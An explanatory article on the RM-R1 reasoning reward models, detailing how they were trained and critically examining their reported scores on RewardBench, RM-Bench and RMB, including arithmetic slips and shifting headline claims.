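# RM-R1's reported results on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB

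## What is RM-R1, and what do the three benchmarks measure?

RM-R1 is a family of six reward models. These are language models that judge which of two AI-written answers to a prompt is better. Xiusi Chen, Gaotang Li and Ziqi Wang, who share first authorship, built RM-R1 with nine colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and three other American universities. They released it in May 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

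The models have 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters and were tested on three public benchmarks: RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The task is roughly the same in all three, which is to pick the answer already marked as better. The benchmarks differ a good deal in who did the marking and in how easily a model can pick the right answer for a bad reason.

### Scalar, generative and reasoning reward models

Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. People compare two answers to a prompt and choose the one they prefer, which produces a preference pair. Developers train a reward model to predict such choices. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the original language model so that its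 answers earn higher rewards. The reward model replaces the human judges in this last step, so any consistent error in its scores can pass into the language model.

Most reward models are scalar: they give each answer a single number and no explanation. The usual recipe, as Miao, Liang and Du (2026) describe it in *AdaJudge*, takes a language model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer and converts it into a score. Training fits the scores to human choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers:

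P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

A generative reward model keeps a language model's ability to write and states its judgement in text. Any capable chatbot becomes one if a developer prompts it to compare two answers. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that scalar models are opaque and that generative models often give superficial reasons. It proposes a "reasoning reward model", a generative model that writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. This model has the same architecture as an ordinary generative reward model but differs in its training and in how much it reasons.

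A scalar model can score a single answer, but RM-R1 has to compare two and returns only the winner. Ranking five answers therefore takes several comparisons, and the model may write up to 8,192 tokens for each one.

### How the authors trained it

Chen and colleagues assembled about 72,000 preference pairs from three public datasets. Most of them, 54,146, come from a cleaned part of Skywork Reward Preference 80K. Another 8,000 come from Code-Preference-Pairs, which matches working programs with deliberately broken ones, and 10,000 come from Math-DPO-10K, which covers mathematics. The researchers classify two-thirds of the pairs as reasoning, a quarter as chat and fewer than a tenth as safety.

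In one subset, which makes up about 30% of the Skywork collection, the rejected answers consistently contained a stray chat-formatting marker that the accepted answers lacked. A model trained on those pairs could have learned to detect the marker and little else, so RM-R1's training data excludes the whole subset.

Three of the six models, the Instruct models, start from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a general-purpose chatbot, and go through two stages of training. The first is distillation, which means learning to imitate reasoning written by stronger models. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 8,700 of the pairs and had it reason to a verdict on each. It picked the wrong answer in roughly 25% of cases, mostly on the harder chat questions. For those cases, they gave OpenAI's o3 the prompt, the faulty reasoning and the correct verdict, and had it write a corrected version. They chose this order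 because Claude did well on easy questions and paid attention to safety, while o3 was stronger on hard questions but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety. Because o3 was given the correct verdict in advance, about a quarter of the reasoning that RM-R1 learned to imitate was written to support a known answer.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on the remaining 64,000 or so pairs. The reward is +1 if the model picks the labelled answer and −1 if it does not, regardless of its reasoning. For each pair, the model writes seven separate judgements, and the algorithm (Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO) compares each one's reward with the average of the seven. If five are right and two are wrong, the average is 3/7, so each right judgement is 4/7 above it and each wrong one is 10/7 below. The algorithm rescales these differences by the spread of the rewards, then makes the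 right judgements more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all seven get the same reward, the comparison makes none of them more or less likely. A small penalty also limits how far the model drifts from where it began the stage.

The other three models, the DeepSeek-distilled ones, start from Qwen models that the company DeepSeek had already taught to reason through distillation on 800,000 examples. The training of these three skips the first stage and uses all the pairs for reinforcement learning.

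### Chain-of-rubrics on a medical question

The prompt for RM-R1's Instruct models sets out a procedure called chain-of-rubrics. The model first classifies the question as reasoning or chat (which includes safety). For a reasoning question, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. For a chat question, it writes a list of criteria, gives each a weight, justifies the weights and compares the answers on each criterion. The DeepSeek-distilled models get a much shorter prompt with instructions only to compare the answers impartially and give a verdict, so they follow the procedure only loosely.

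Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a user who asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Chatbot A only lists eleven symptoms. Chatbot B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms in a sentence or two each, and advises seeing a doctor. B's answer is labelled as the better one.

RM-R1 classifies the question as chat and sets four criteria: accuracy (40%), comprehensiveness (30%), clarity (20%) and helpfulness (10%). Its stated reason for putting accuracy first is that medical information has to be correct. It then judges that two items in A's list, "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss", are not typical of the disease, and picks B. The paper compares this with a version trained by reinforcement learning without the distillation stage. That model weights relevance at 40% and comprehensiveness and clarity at 30% each, does not check whether the symptoms are right,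 and picks A for its range and tidy layout.

*RM-R1: Reward Modeling as Reasoning* interprets this as evidence that distillation teaches a model to find the criterion that matters. That may be true, but this is a single example selected for the paper, and its medical reasoning is doubtful. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, and swelling of the hands and feet is a classic early sign that A lists and B does not. RM-R1 reached the labelled verdict partly through a doubtful claim, and a reward that checks only the verdict would still have given it full credit.

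### Where the labels come from

RewardBench is the oldest of the three benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published it in 2024. They built it largely out of existing test sets, choosing pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that a person can verify. It has four sections:

- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets a strong model's answer against a weak one's, for example GPT-4 Turbo against the small model Alpaca 7B.
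- Chat-hard (456) contains trick questions and near misses, many of them written to fool AI judges.
- Safety (740) rewards refusing dangerous requests, and also rewards answering harmless ones that merely sound alarming.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and reference solutions in mathematics with a model's wrong ones.

The RewardBench paper lists 1,431 pairs for reasoning and 740 for safety. Chen and colleagues swap the two numbers in their appendix.

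The slip does not affect the scores. A reward model gets a point each time it ranks the labelled answer higher, and random guessing scores 50%. The overall figure in the RM-R1 paper is the unweighted mean of the four section percentages, so a single chat pair counts about four times as much as the average reasoning pair. Lambert and colleagues' original formula also included a fifth section of older test sets at half weight. This is partly why the reward model ArmoRM scores 89.0 in their table and 90.4 in the RM-R1 paper. Comparing RewardBench totals across papers therefore requires some care.

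A pair that sets a strong model against a weak one has an obvious weakness: a judge can win by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, set out to close that gap. Working at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, they had GPT-4o write both the good answer and the bad one wherever they could. The labels come from a different check in each domain:

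- For chat (129 prompts), they got GPT-4o to slip a factual error into its own correct answer, and human annotators confirmed that the first version was right and the second wrong.
- For math (529) and code (228), they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong answer, using known solutions and automatic tests to tell which was which.
- For safety (441), the right response depends on whether the request is truly harmful. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

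The number of chat prompts is uncertain. The paper's table has 129, which Chen and colleagues also use, but its text has 183.

### One RM-Bench item, nine comparisons

Each RM-Bench prompt comes with a good answer and a bad one, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The benchmark compares every good version with every bad version, making nine comparisons per prompt.

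For the prompt "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?", the concise good answer describes the cat as a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition, in which the cat is both alive and dead until observed. The concise bad answer only changes "superposition" to "entanglement", which is wrong because entanglement concerns linked particles, not a single thing in two states at once. The longer versions of the bad answer repeat this error but include more detail.

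The table shows how a judge would perform if it knew no physics and chose the longer, more formatted answer, picking at random when the styles match.

| | Bad answer concise | Bad answer detailed | Bad answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good answer concise** | Normal: coin toss | Hard: wrong | Hard: wrong |
| **Good answer detailed** | Easy: right | Normal: coin toss | Hard: wrong |
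| **Good answer detailed, with Markdown** | Easy: right | Easy: right | Normal: coin toss |

It scores 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. Its average is 50%, the same as random guessing, so its behavior is visible only when the scores are split by difficulty.

Real scalar models show the same tendency. Liu and colleagues tested one, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, on a version of the cat question. It gave the correct short answer 4.48 and the wrong short answer 4.47, so the error barely changed the score. A wrong answer with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics got 4.66, higher than the correct answer's score. The problem persists with newer base models. Miao and colleagues trained a conventional scalar reward model on Qwen3-8B and measured 93.1% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons but 34.8% on the hard ones, well below chance. A model's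 overall RM-Bench score is the mean of its four domain scores, and each domain score weights easy, normal and hard comparisons equally.

### RMB and the best-of-N test

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), also mostly at Fudan, built *RMB* because they worried that existing benchmarks covered too few of the situations in which people use chatbots. They drew most of their prompts from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations, and kept 2,134 requests for help and 1,021 attempts to elicit something harmful. The requests for help test helpfulness across 37 scenarios, from translation to role play, and the other prompts test harmlessness across 12, such as privacy, hate and self-harm. Fourteen language models wrote the answers.

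RMB's labels come from GPT-4. For each prompt, it listed up to five features that a good answer should have, then scored every answer from 1 to 5 against them. RM-R1 does something similar with chat questions. Two answers with different scores form a pair if the gap is under 2.5 points. Three people independently judged a random sample of 200 pairs, and GPT-4's labels agreed with human choices 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. A reward model that always matched human choices would therefore still lose marks on RMB.

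The benchmark's own tables list 17,131 pairs and 3,786 best-of-N items. The best-of-N items are the benchmark's main novelty. Each has a winning answer and at least two losing ones, and the reward model passes only if it ranks the winner above every loser. A judge that is right 80% of the time on any single comparison, with independent errors, would pass about 51% of the items that have three losers. The format imitates a common use of reward models, in which a chatbot drafts several answers and the user sees only the one that the reward model ranks first.

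RMB's overall score is the mean of four numbers: pairwise and best-of-N accuracy on helpfulness, and the same two on harmlessness. Random guessing would get at most a quarter of the best-of-N items right, so chance on RMB is below 38%, compared with 50% on RewardBench. A score of 70% is therefore further above chance on RMB than on RewardBench. Chen and colleagues nonetheless base their main claim on an average that gives the three benchmarks equal weight.

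## Does RM-R1 beat much larger models, and by how much?

RM-R1 does beat much larger models on that average. Its best model has 32 billion parameters and scores 81.5, while the strongest model outside RM-R1 has 70 billion and scores 78.8. The lead of 2.7 percentage points comes entirely from RM-Bench, because RM-R1's model scores lower than the larger one on RewardBench and RMB.

The table compares RM-R1's three strongest models with three rivals, using scores Chen and colleagues give on the project's website. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward are scalar reward models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot from 2024, serves as a generative reward model.

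| Model | Parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled | 32B | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| RM-R1, Instruct | 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled | 14B | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| INF-ORM | 70B | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| Nemotron | 340B | 92.0 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 77.1 |

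The 14B model is the most impressive for its size. It beats INF-ORM by 0.8 points with a fifth of the parameters. The other three RM-R1 models do less well. The 14B Instruct model averages 77.8, just above GPT-4o and a point below INF-ORM. The two 7B models average 73.9 and 69.2, well short of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model of about their size. (The website gives the Skywork model an average of 77.5, but its three scores work out at 77.3.)

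The Skywork model, with 8 billion parameters, also scores slightly higher than Nemotron, which has 340 billion. Size is evidently a weak predictor of a reward model's scores on these tests, so beating a much larger model is less impressive than it sounds.

### Where the 2.7 points come from

The 32B DeepSeek-distilled model scores 2.7 points higher than INF-ORM on average across the three benchmarks. It is 13.0 points ahead on RM-Bench, mostly because of math and code, but 4.2 behind on RewardBench and 0.7 behind on RMB.

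The 32B Instruct model's results are more even. It is 3.7 points behind INF-ORM on RewardBench but 8.2 ahead on RM-Bench and 2.5 ahead on RMB, for an average lead of 2.3 points. It also beats its DeepSeek-distilled counterpart on two of the three benchmarks, but its average is lower because it is 4.8 points behind on RM-Bench.

No RM-R1 model comes first on RewardBench or RMB. Six rivals score above 91.4 on RewardBench. On RMB, the 32B Instruct model comes second with 73.0, behind GPT-4o's 73.8. Most of that gap comes from RMB's pairwise helpfulness test, where GPT-4o gets 81.5% and RM-R1 gets 79.1%. On the other three parts of RMB, the two are within half a point. On RMB overall, the 32B DeepSeek-distilled model trails all three rivals in the table.

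Without RM-Bench, INF-ORM has the highest average at 82.8, followed by the 32B Instruct model at 82.2. The DeepSeek-distilled model, which has the highest average across all three benchmarks, falls to fourth of the six, behind Nemotron.

### The case for averaging

The researchers use an average because, they argue, the leaders on RewardBench do poorly on the other tests. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, scores 93.8 on RewardBench but 67.3 on RM-Bench and 60.2 on RMB.

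INF-ORM has a similar weakness. It gets 91.8% of RM-Bench's easy comparisons right but only 44.8% of the hard ones, where style favors the wrong answer and guessing would get about 50%. The 32B DeepSeek-distilled model gets 89.5% of the easy comparisons and 76.7% of the hard ones. This difference matters to developers who don't want to train a chatbot to pad its answers, and RewardBench alone would not have shown it.

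Giving each benchmark the same weight is harder to justify, because RM-Bench then has the most influence on the ranking. Scores for the six models in the table span 14.4 points on RM-Bench, 8.4 on RewardBench and 5.3 on RMB.

Still, RM-R1's first place does not depend on the exact weights. If RewardBench and RMB split the remaining weight evenly, RM-Bench's share would have to fall from a third to below 16% before INF-ORM overtook the 32B DeepSeek-distilled RM-R1 model.

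A hypothetical rival with the best competing score on each benchmark (INF-ORM's 95.1 on RewardBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro's 75.2 on RM-Bench and GPT-4o's 73.8 on RMB) would average 81.4, just below RM-R1's 81.5. This comparison is useful because several strong models have no average. Salesforce's 70B SFR-Judge, for example, scores 92.7 on RewardBench but has no score on the other two. To overtake RM-R1, it would need a higher score than any rival in the paper on at least one of those two.

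DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a generative reward model that also reasons before judging, is the competitor most similar to RM-R1. It has no RM-Bench score either. RM-R1's 14B Instruct model is about half its size and beats it by 2.2 points on RewardBench but by only 0.2 points on RMB.

### What "up to 4.9%" means

In the abstract of the ICLR paper, Chen and colleagues write that their models outperform much larger open-weight models, such as INF-ORM, and proprietary ones, such as GPT-4o, "by up to 4.9%". They do not define the figure. It matches the relative gain over GPT-4o on the three-benchmark average:

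81.5 / 77.7 = 1.049

Reading the 4.9% as a relative improvement is an inference, though it matches the scores to one decimal place. RM-R1 leads GPT-4o by 3.8 percentage points and INF-ORM by 2.7 points (3.4% in relative terms), so reading 4.9% as percentage points would overstate both leads.

The words "up to" are also misleading because 4.9% understates RM-R1's lead over some well-known models. Its relative gain is 5.7% over Nemotron and about 13% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averages 71.9. If the inference is right, 4.9% is the margin over the best proprietary model in the comparison, which is a fair figure to report.

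### The earlier figure of 13.8%

In the abstract of the paper's first version, from May 2025, Chen and colleagues claimed a much larger lead of "up to 13.8%" over models including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, a very large open-weight model from Meta. They didn't define this figure either. It matches a gap on RM-Bench alone, between the 32B DeepSeek-distilled model (83.9) and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (70.1), the best rival in that version's table.

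If so, the figure for beating "much larger" models came from a comparison with a model a quarter of RM-R1's size. Neither Llama-3.1-405B nor GPT-4o appeared in that version's RM-Bench table. The main text of the same version reported a lead of up to 12.8% over the previous best, which doesn't correspond to any rival's score in the table.

The researchers later added more competing models to the RM-Bench comparison, including GPT-4o at 72.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 75.2. RM-R1's scores stayed the same, but its lead over the best competing model shrank from 13.8 points to 8.7.

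The earlier 13.8% and the later 4.9% appear to measure different things, so the fall does not mean that RM-R1 got worse or that its lead shrank by two-thirds. The 13.8% is a gap in points on RM-R1's best benchmark, and the 4.9% is a relative gain on the average of three benchmarks. As a relative gain, the original 13.8 points would have been 19.7%.

The wording of the claim changed along with the number:

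- In May 2025, the abstract claimed "state-of-the-art or near state-of-the-art performance of generative RMs" on several benchmarks.
- The ICLR abstract claims "superior performance across three reward model benchmarks on average". It replaces Llama-3.1-405B with INF-ORM, which has a score on all three.
- In their ICLR slides, Chen and colleagues combine the two. They keep the older claim and the Llama-3.1-405B example, but attach the newer 4.9%.
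- The project website has the boldest wording, that RM-R1 models "consistently outperform larger counterparts".

The scores support the ICLR abstract best. "Consistently" is wrong, since four larger models beat every RM-R1 model on RewardBench.

### A corrected RewardBench score

The first version also gave the 32B Instruct model an overall RewardBench score of 92.9, but the mean of its four section scores is 91.4 (95.3 for chat, 83.1 for chat-hard, 91.9 for safety and 95.2 for reasoning). The later version of the paper and the project website both give 91.4, and the section scores have not changed, so 92.9 was probably an arithmetic or copying error. The totals for the other five RM-R1 models agree with their section scores.

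The 1.5 points matter because the first version said that the model led all existing generative reward models on RewardBench and beat models with up to 340 billion parameters. A score of 92.9 put it just ahead of SFR-Judge (92.7) and Nemotron (92.0), but 91.4 puts it behind both.

It also falls behind Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, a generative model that scores 93.3 and was missing from the first version's table. The researchers mark that score for possible data contamination, meaning the model may have seen test questions during training. Even without that score, SFR-Judge's result disproves the claim.

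The correction also changes which RM-R1 model is best overall. The 32B Instruct model would lead the table with an average of 81.7 if its RewardBench score were 92.9, but with the corrected score of 91.4 it comes second to its DeepSeek-distilled counterpart.

### The comparisons with Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o

Llama-3.1-405B is the largest model that the researchers compare with RM-R1, and the only score they give for it is 84.1 on RewardBench. RM-R1's 32B Instruct model scores 7.3 points higher, and its 7B Instruct model scores 1.1 points higher.

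This comparison is weak evidence about RM-R1's method. Llama-3.1-405B is a general-purpose chatbot with a judging prompt, and it does no better than the 70B version, which scores 84.0. Chen and colleagues also report that the 32B Qwen Instruct model they started from scored 85.8 on RewardBench before any of their training, so it was already ahead of Llama-3.1-405B. The 4.9% on the ICLR slides cannot come from this comparison either, because the gap is larger and Llama-3.1-405B has no three-benchmark average.

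The comparison with GPT-4o covers all three benchmarks, but GPT-4o's average of 77.7 combines scores from two releases of the model. The RewardBench and RM-Bench scores are for the August 2024 release. The RMB score of 73.8 is for the May 2024 release, which Zhou and colleagues tested for their own leaderboard, and all four component scores match theirs to three decimal places.

The mismatch is too small to erase RM-R1's lead. To reach an average of 81.5, the August release would need about 85 on RMB, more than 11 points above the highest RMB score in the paper. The exact margin is less certain. A three-point change in the August release's RMB score would move GPT-4o's average by one point, shrinking the 4.9% margin to roughly 3.6% if the score rose or widening it to roughly 6.3% if it fell.

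## Which domains, training steps and model sizes produce the scores?

Math and code account for more than four-fifths of the 32B DeepSeek-distilled RM-R1 model's lead over INF-ORM on RM-Bench. RM-Bench is the only one of the three benchmarks where this model beats INF-ORM. In chat and safety, RM-R1 is roughly level with the best rivals and sometimes behind them.

Of the training steps, reinforcement learning raises the RewardBench score the most, and distillation raises it very little. Writing out reasoning, rather than giving only a verdict, matters much more on RM-Bench and RMB than on RewardBench.

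### Math and code

The table shows RM-Bench scores by domain, as Chen and colleagues give them.

| Model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled, 32B | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 |
| RM-R1, Instruct, 32B | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled, 7B | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 |
| RM-R1, Instruct, 7B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.6 | 73.9 | 63.7 | 91.3 |
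| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 66.3 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 94.8 |

The 32B DeepSeek-distilled model beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best rival in both domains, by 17.9 points in math and 10.4 in code. Code is still much harder for RM-R1 than math, probably because a math problem usually has one final answer that the model can work out and compare, whereas it has to trace a program without running it.

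The 8B Skywork reward model scores 95.7 in safety, slightly above RM-R1's best. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose chatbot, has the highest chat score, 78.6, but does poorly elsewhere, with about 50% in math and code. Across all domains, it gets more of the hard comparisons right (69.4%) than the easy ones (57.5%), so it seems to favor short, plain answers.

That bias is the opposite of INF-ORM's, so a high score on hard comparisons is not enough to show that a judge ignores style. RM-R1's lead on the hard comparisons is more convincing because its best model scores only 12.8 points lower on them than on the easy ones, while INF-ORM scores 47.0 points lower.

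### Chat, safety and everyday requests

On RewardBench, training improved the 32B Instruct model most in its two weakest sections, raising chat-hard from 74.3 to 83.1 and reasoning from 86.3 to 95.2. Safety rose from 86.8 to 91.9. Chat fell slightly, from 95.8 to 95.3, but it had little room to improve.

RMB gives a less flattering picture of RM-R1 as a judge of ordinary requests. Eurus-RM-7b in the table below is a scalar model.

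| Model | Helpfulness, pairwise | Helpfulness, best-of-N | Harmlessness, pairwise | Harmlessness, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, Instruct, 32B | 79.1 | 63.6 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled, 32B | 78.2 | 62.0 | 77.1 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 81.8 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 54.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats the Instruct model by 4.7 and 6.9 points on the two helpfulness tests but scores 4.5 and 16.4 points lower on the two harmlessness tests. GPT-4o equals or beats RM-R1 on all four tests. Eurus-RM-7b, which writes no reasoning, beats every RM-R1 model on helpfulness. For a developer who mainly wants to rank answers to everyday requests, these scores offer little reason to use a model that writes long judgements.

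### What the starting model contributes

The 7B DeepSeek-distilled model scores 83.9 in RM-Bench math, above the 32B Instruct model's 80.2. But it is the weakest RM-R1 model overall, and its RMB score of 55.1 is 11.3 points below the 7B Instruct model's. Its math ability probably came from the starting model, because RM-R1's training alone is unlikely to have made such a small model that good at math while leaving it that poor at everything else.

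*Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for DeepSeek-R1, the large model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to train the smaller distilled models. Without any training as a reward model, DeepSeek-R1 gets 95.6 on RewardBench's reasoning section but only 73.7 on chat-hard and 73.3 on safety. RM-R1's 32B DeepSeek-distilled model gets 96.8, 80.3 and 91.1. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek-R1 is far larger, but it also suggests that preference training adds more in safety and difficult chat than in reasoning.

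### Reasoning against answer-only training

To find out what the reasoning adds, Chen and colleagues trained the same 32B Qwen model to output only the correct verdict, with no reasoning before it. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce a given output.

| Training of the 32B Instruct model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, all data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
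| Distillation, then answers only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| RM-R1 (distillation, then RL) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| Answers only, 9,000 examples | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.8 |
| Distillation only, 9,000 examples | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |

(The paper prints 76.6 for the fourth average, but the three scores work out at 76.8.)

Reasoning adds 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. Without it, the 32B Instruct model's average would fall below those of GPT-4o and INF-ORM, so reasoning accounts for its lead over them. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because RM-R1 also replaces supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

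The two runs on 9,000 examples both use supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs. The distilled model, which is trained with reasoning, still scores more than two points higher on average than the answer-only model, and about three-quarters of that gain comes from RMB. But the distilled model also learns from text written by Claude and o3, while the answer-only model gets just the labels, so some of the gain may come from the stronger teachers rather than from reasoning itself.

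The difference on RMB may also be large because answer-only training makes the model worse. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older and larger chatbot from the same series, scores 72.3 on RMB without any training as a judge. If the 32B model started near that level, reasoning training mostly preserved an ability that answer-only training damaged. The second row of the table is consistent with this explanation, since a model that scores 72.0 after distillation drops to 65.4 after further training on answers alone.

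Guo and colleagues ran a similar test with DeepSeek-distilled models, the same starting points as half of the RM-R1 family. Using the same data, they trained one set to reason before judging and another, called DirectJudge, to judge immediately. At 32B, the reasoning version scored 91.2 on RewardBench and DirectJudge scored 90.4. Scores on individual sections changed more than the overall score, and in both directions. Reasoning before judging raised the reasoning section from 90.9 to 98.3 and safety from 89.5 to 90.7, but lowered chat-hard from 85.1 to 81.1 and easy chat from 96.1 to 94.7. At 7B, it raised the reasoning section by 10.5 points and lowered safety by 4.8.

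Both experiments therefore show little overall benefit on RewardBench. Guo and colleagues' section scores show why an average can hide a real effect, and suggest that writing at length before a verdict helps most on tasks that require calculation.

### Is reinforcement learning alone insufficient?

Chen and colleagues argue that distillation is "crucial". Their evidence is an ablation, an experiment that starts with the untrained 32B Qwen model, adds the parts of the method one at a time, and measures RewardBench scores.

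| Version | Chat | Chat-hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| RL with a plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| + rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| + sorting questions into chat and reasoning | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| + distillation before RL (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

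Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt accounts for 3.7 points of the 5.6-point gain. The two changes to the prompt add 1.3 points, and distillation adds 0.6. The paper describes reinforcement learning with the plain prompt as a slight improvement on hard chat and reasoning, but it raises those scores by 7.2 and 8.1 points.

Distillation lowers the reasoning score by 1.1 points, although the paper also describes it as an improvement "across all axes". Chat-hard and safety rise by half a point or less. Nearly all the benefit is in easy chat, where distillation recovers most of what reinforcement learning had lost. Three points in that section amount to about 11 of its 358 pairs.

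Distillation appeared far more important in the paper's first version, where it added 3.1 points on RewardBench. Correcting the final score from 92.9 to 91.4 removes 1.5 of those points. The rest disappeared because the version without distillation scores higher in the later table than in the first. The paper kept much the same conclusion about distillation, even though it lost most of the RewardBench evidence for it.

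Distillation on 9,000 examples is enough to bring the model to 72.0 on RMB, one point short of the finished RM-R1. In training at 14B without distillation, the model's judgements grew steadily longer and its reward dropped sharply near the end. With distillation, the judgements first became shorter and then lengthened again, and the reward rose smoothly. Distillation may well make training more reliable, but it is unclear whether good scores on RM-Bench or RMB require it, because the ablation covers only RewardBench. The DeepSeek-distilled models have the highest average without being trained on Claude's or o3's judgements, though they started with general reasoning training.

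Reinforcement learning after distillation has a clearer effect, raising the 32B Instruct model's scores by 2.4 points on RewardBench, 2.8 on RM-Bench and 1.0 on RMB, although it also uses about seven times as many preference pairs as distillation.

An appendix to the paper offers a mathematical reason to expect such a gain. Suppose a model can judge by a sound criterion or by a shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer. The two disagree in a fraction ε of the distillation examples and in a larger fraction δ of the cases that the model meets during reinforcement learning. Dropping the shortcut then reduces the model's errors by ε in the first stage and by δ in the second:

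gain under imitation = ε, gain under RL = δ, with ε < δ

If ε is 1% and δ is 10%, the second stage gives ten times the incentive to drop the shortcut. The proof is simple and correct, but it holds only if ε is smaller than δ. The appendix justifies this by assuming that developers filter out poor examples before distillation, which also removes many of the cases where the shortcut fails. RM-R1's procedure fits that assumption loosely, since the researchers kept the pairs that Claude got wrong and had o3 correct the reasoning.

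### Three model sizes

Larger RM-R1 models have higher average scores. The Instruct models average 73.9 at 7B, 77.8 at 14B and 81.2 at 32B, and the DeepSeek-distilled models average 69.2, 79.6 and 81.5 at the same sizes. Size helps the Instruct models most in math and code, where the 32B model scores 13.2 and 12.2 points higher than the 7B model on RM-Bench, compared with only 1.3 points higher in safety.

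Larger reward models don't score higher in every family. The 20B version of InternLM2's scalar reward model averages 73.6, slightly less than the 7B version's 73.9. Chen and colleagues also mention Skywork, whose 8B model beats its 27B one, but the 8B model is built on Meta's Llama and the 27B on Google's Gemma, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

RM-R1 goes further and states that its results "strongly support a scaling law". The paper calculates each Instruct model's relative improvement over the same model before training, fits a straight line through the three values, and extends it to hypothetical 3B and 72B models. A straight line has two adjustable parameters, so three points provide very little test of the fit. The trend also cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

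The DeepSeek-distilled models are a further reason for caution, because they gain 10.4 points between 7B and 14B but only 1.9 between 14B and 32B. The evidence supports the claim that 32B is better than 7B with this training, but it isn't a good basis for predicting a 72B model's score.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Chen and colleagues trained versions of the 14B DeepSeek-distilled model with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens per judgement, and tested each version under its training limit. The average score over the three benchmarks rose with the limit.

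Using the same token limit in training and testing is fair in that no model has to stop earlier than it learned to, but it also means that both limits rose together. A model with an 8,192-token limit may score higher because it thinks longer during the test or because it learned more from longer attempts in training, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

Guo and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning length at test time. They cut off the reasoning of trained 7B, 14B and 32B models at different lengths on RewardBench, and accuracy rose with the allowed length at every model size. But their design has the reverse problem, because a model that has learned to reason at length may do badly when interrupted, even if a model trained to be brief would have done well at the same length.

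The most informative later experiment is in *Think-RM* by Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), who trained an 8B Llama model on about 6,000 preference pairs in several ways and compared the results on RM-Bench. One version wrote short explanations and took a majority vote over 16 judgments of each pair. It scored 68.6 and used about 6,300 tokens. Another version wrote one long chain of reasoning and scored 75.2 with about 3,200 tokens. Most of the difference was in math, and scores on code barely differed.

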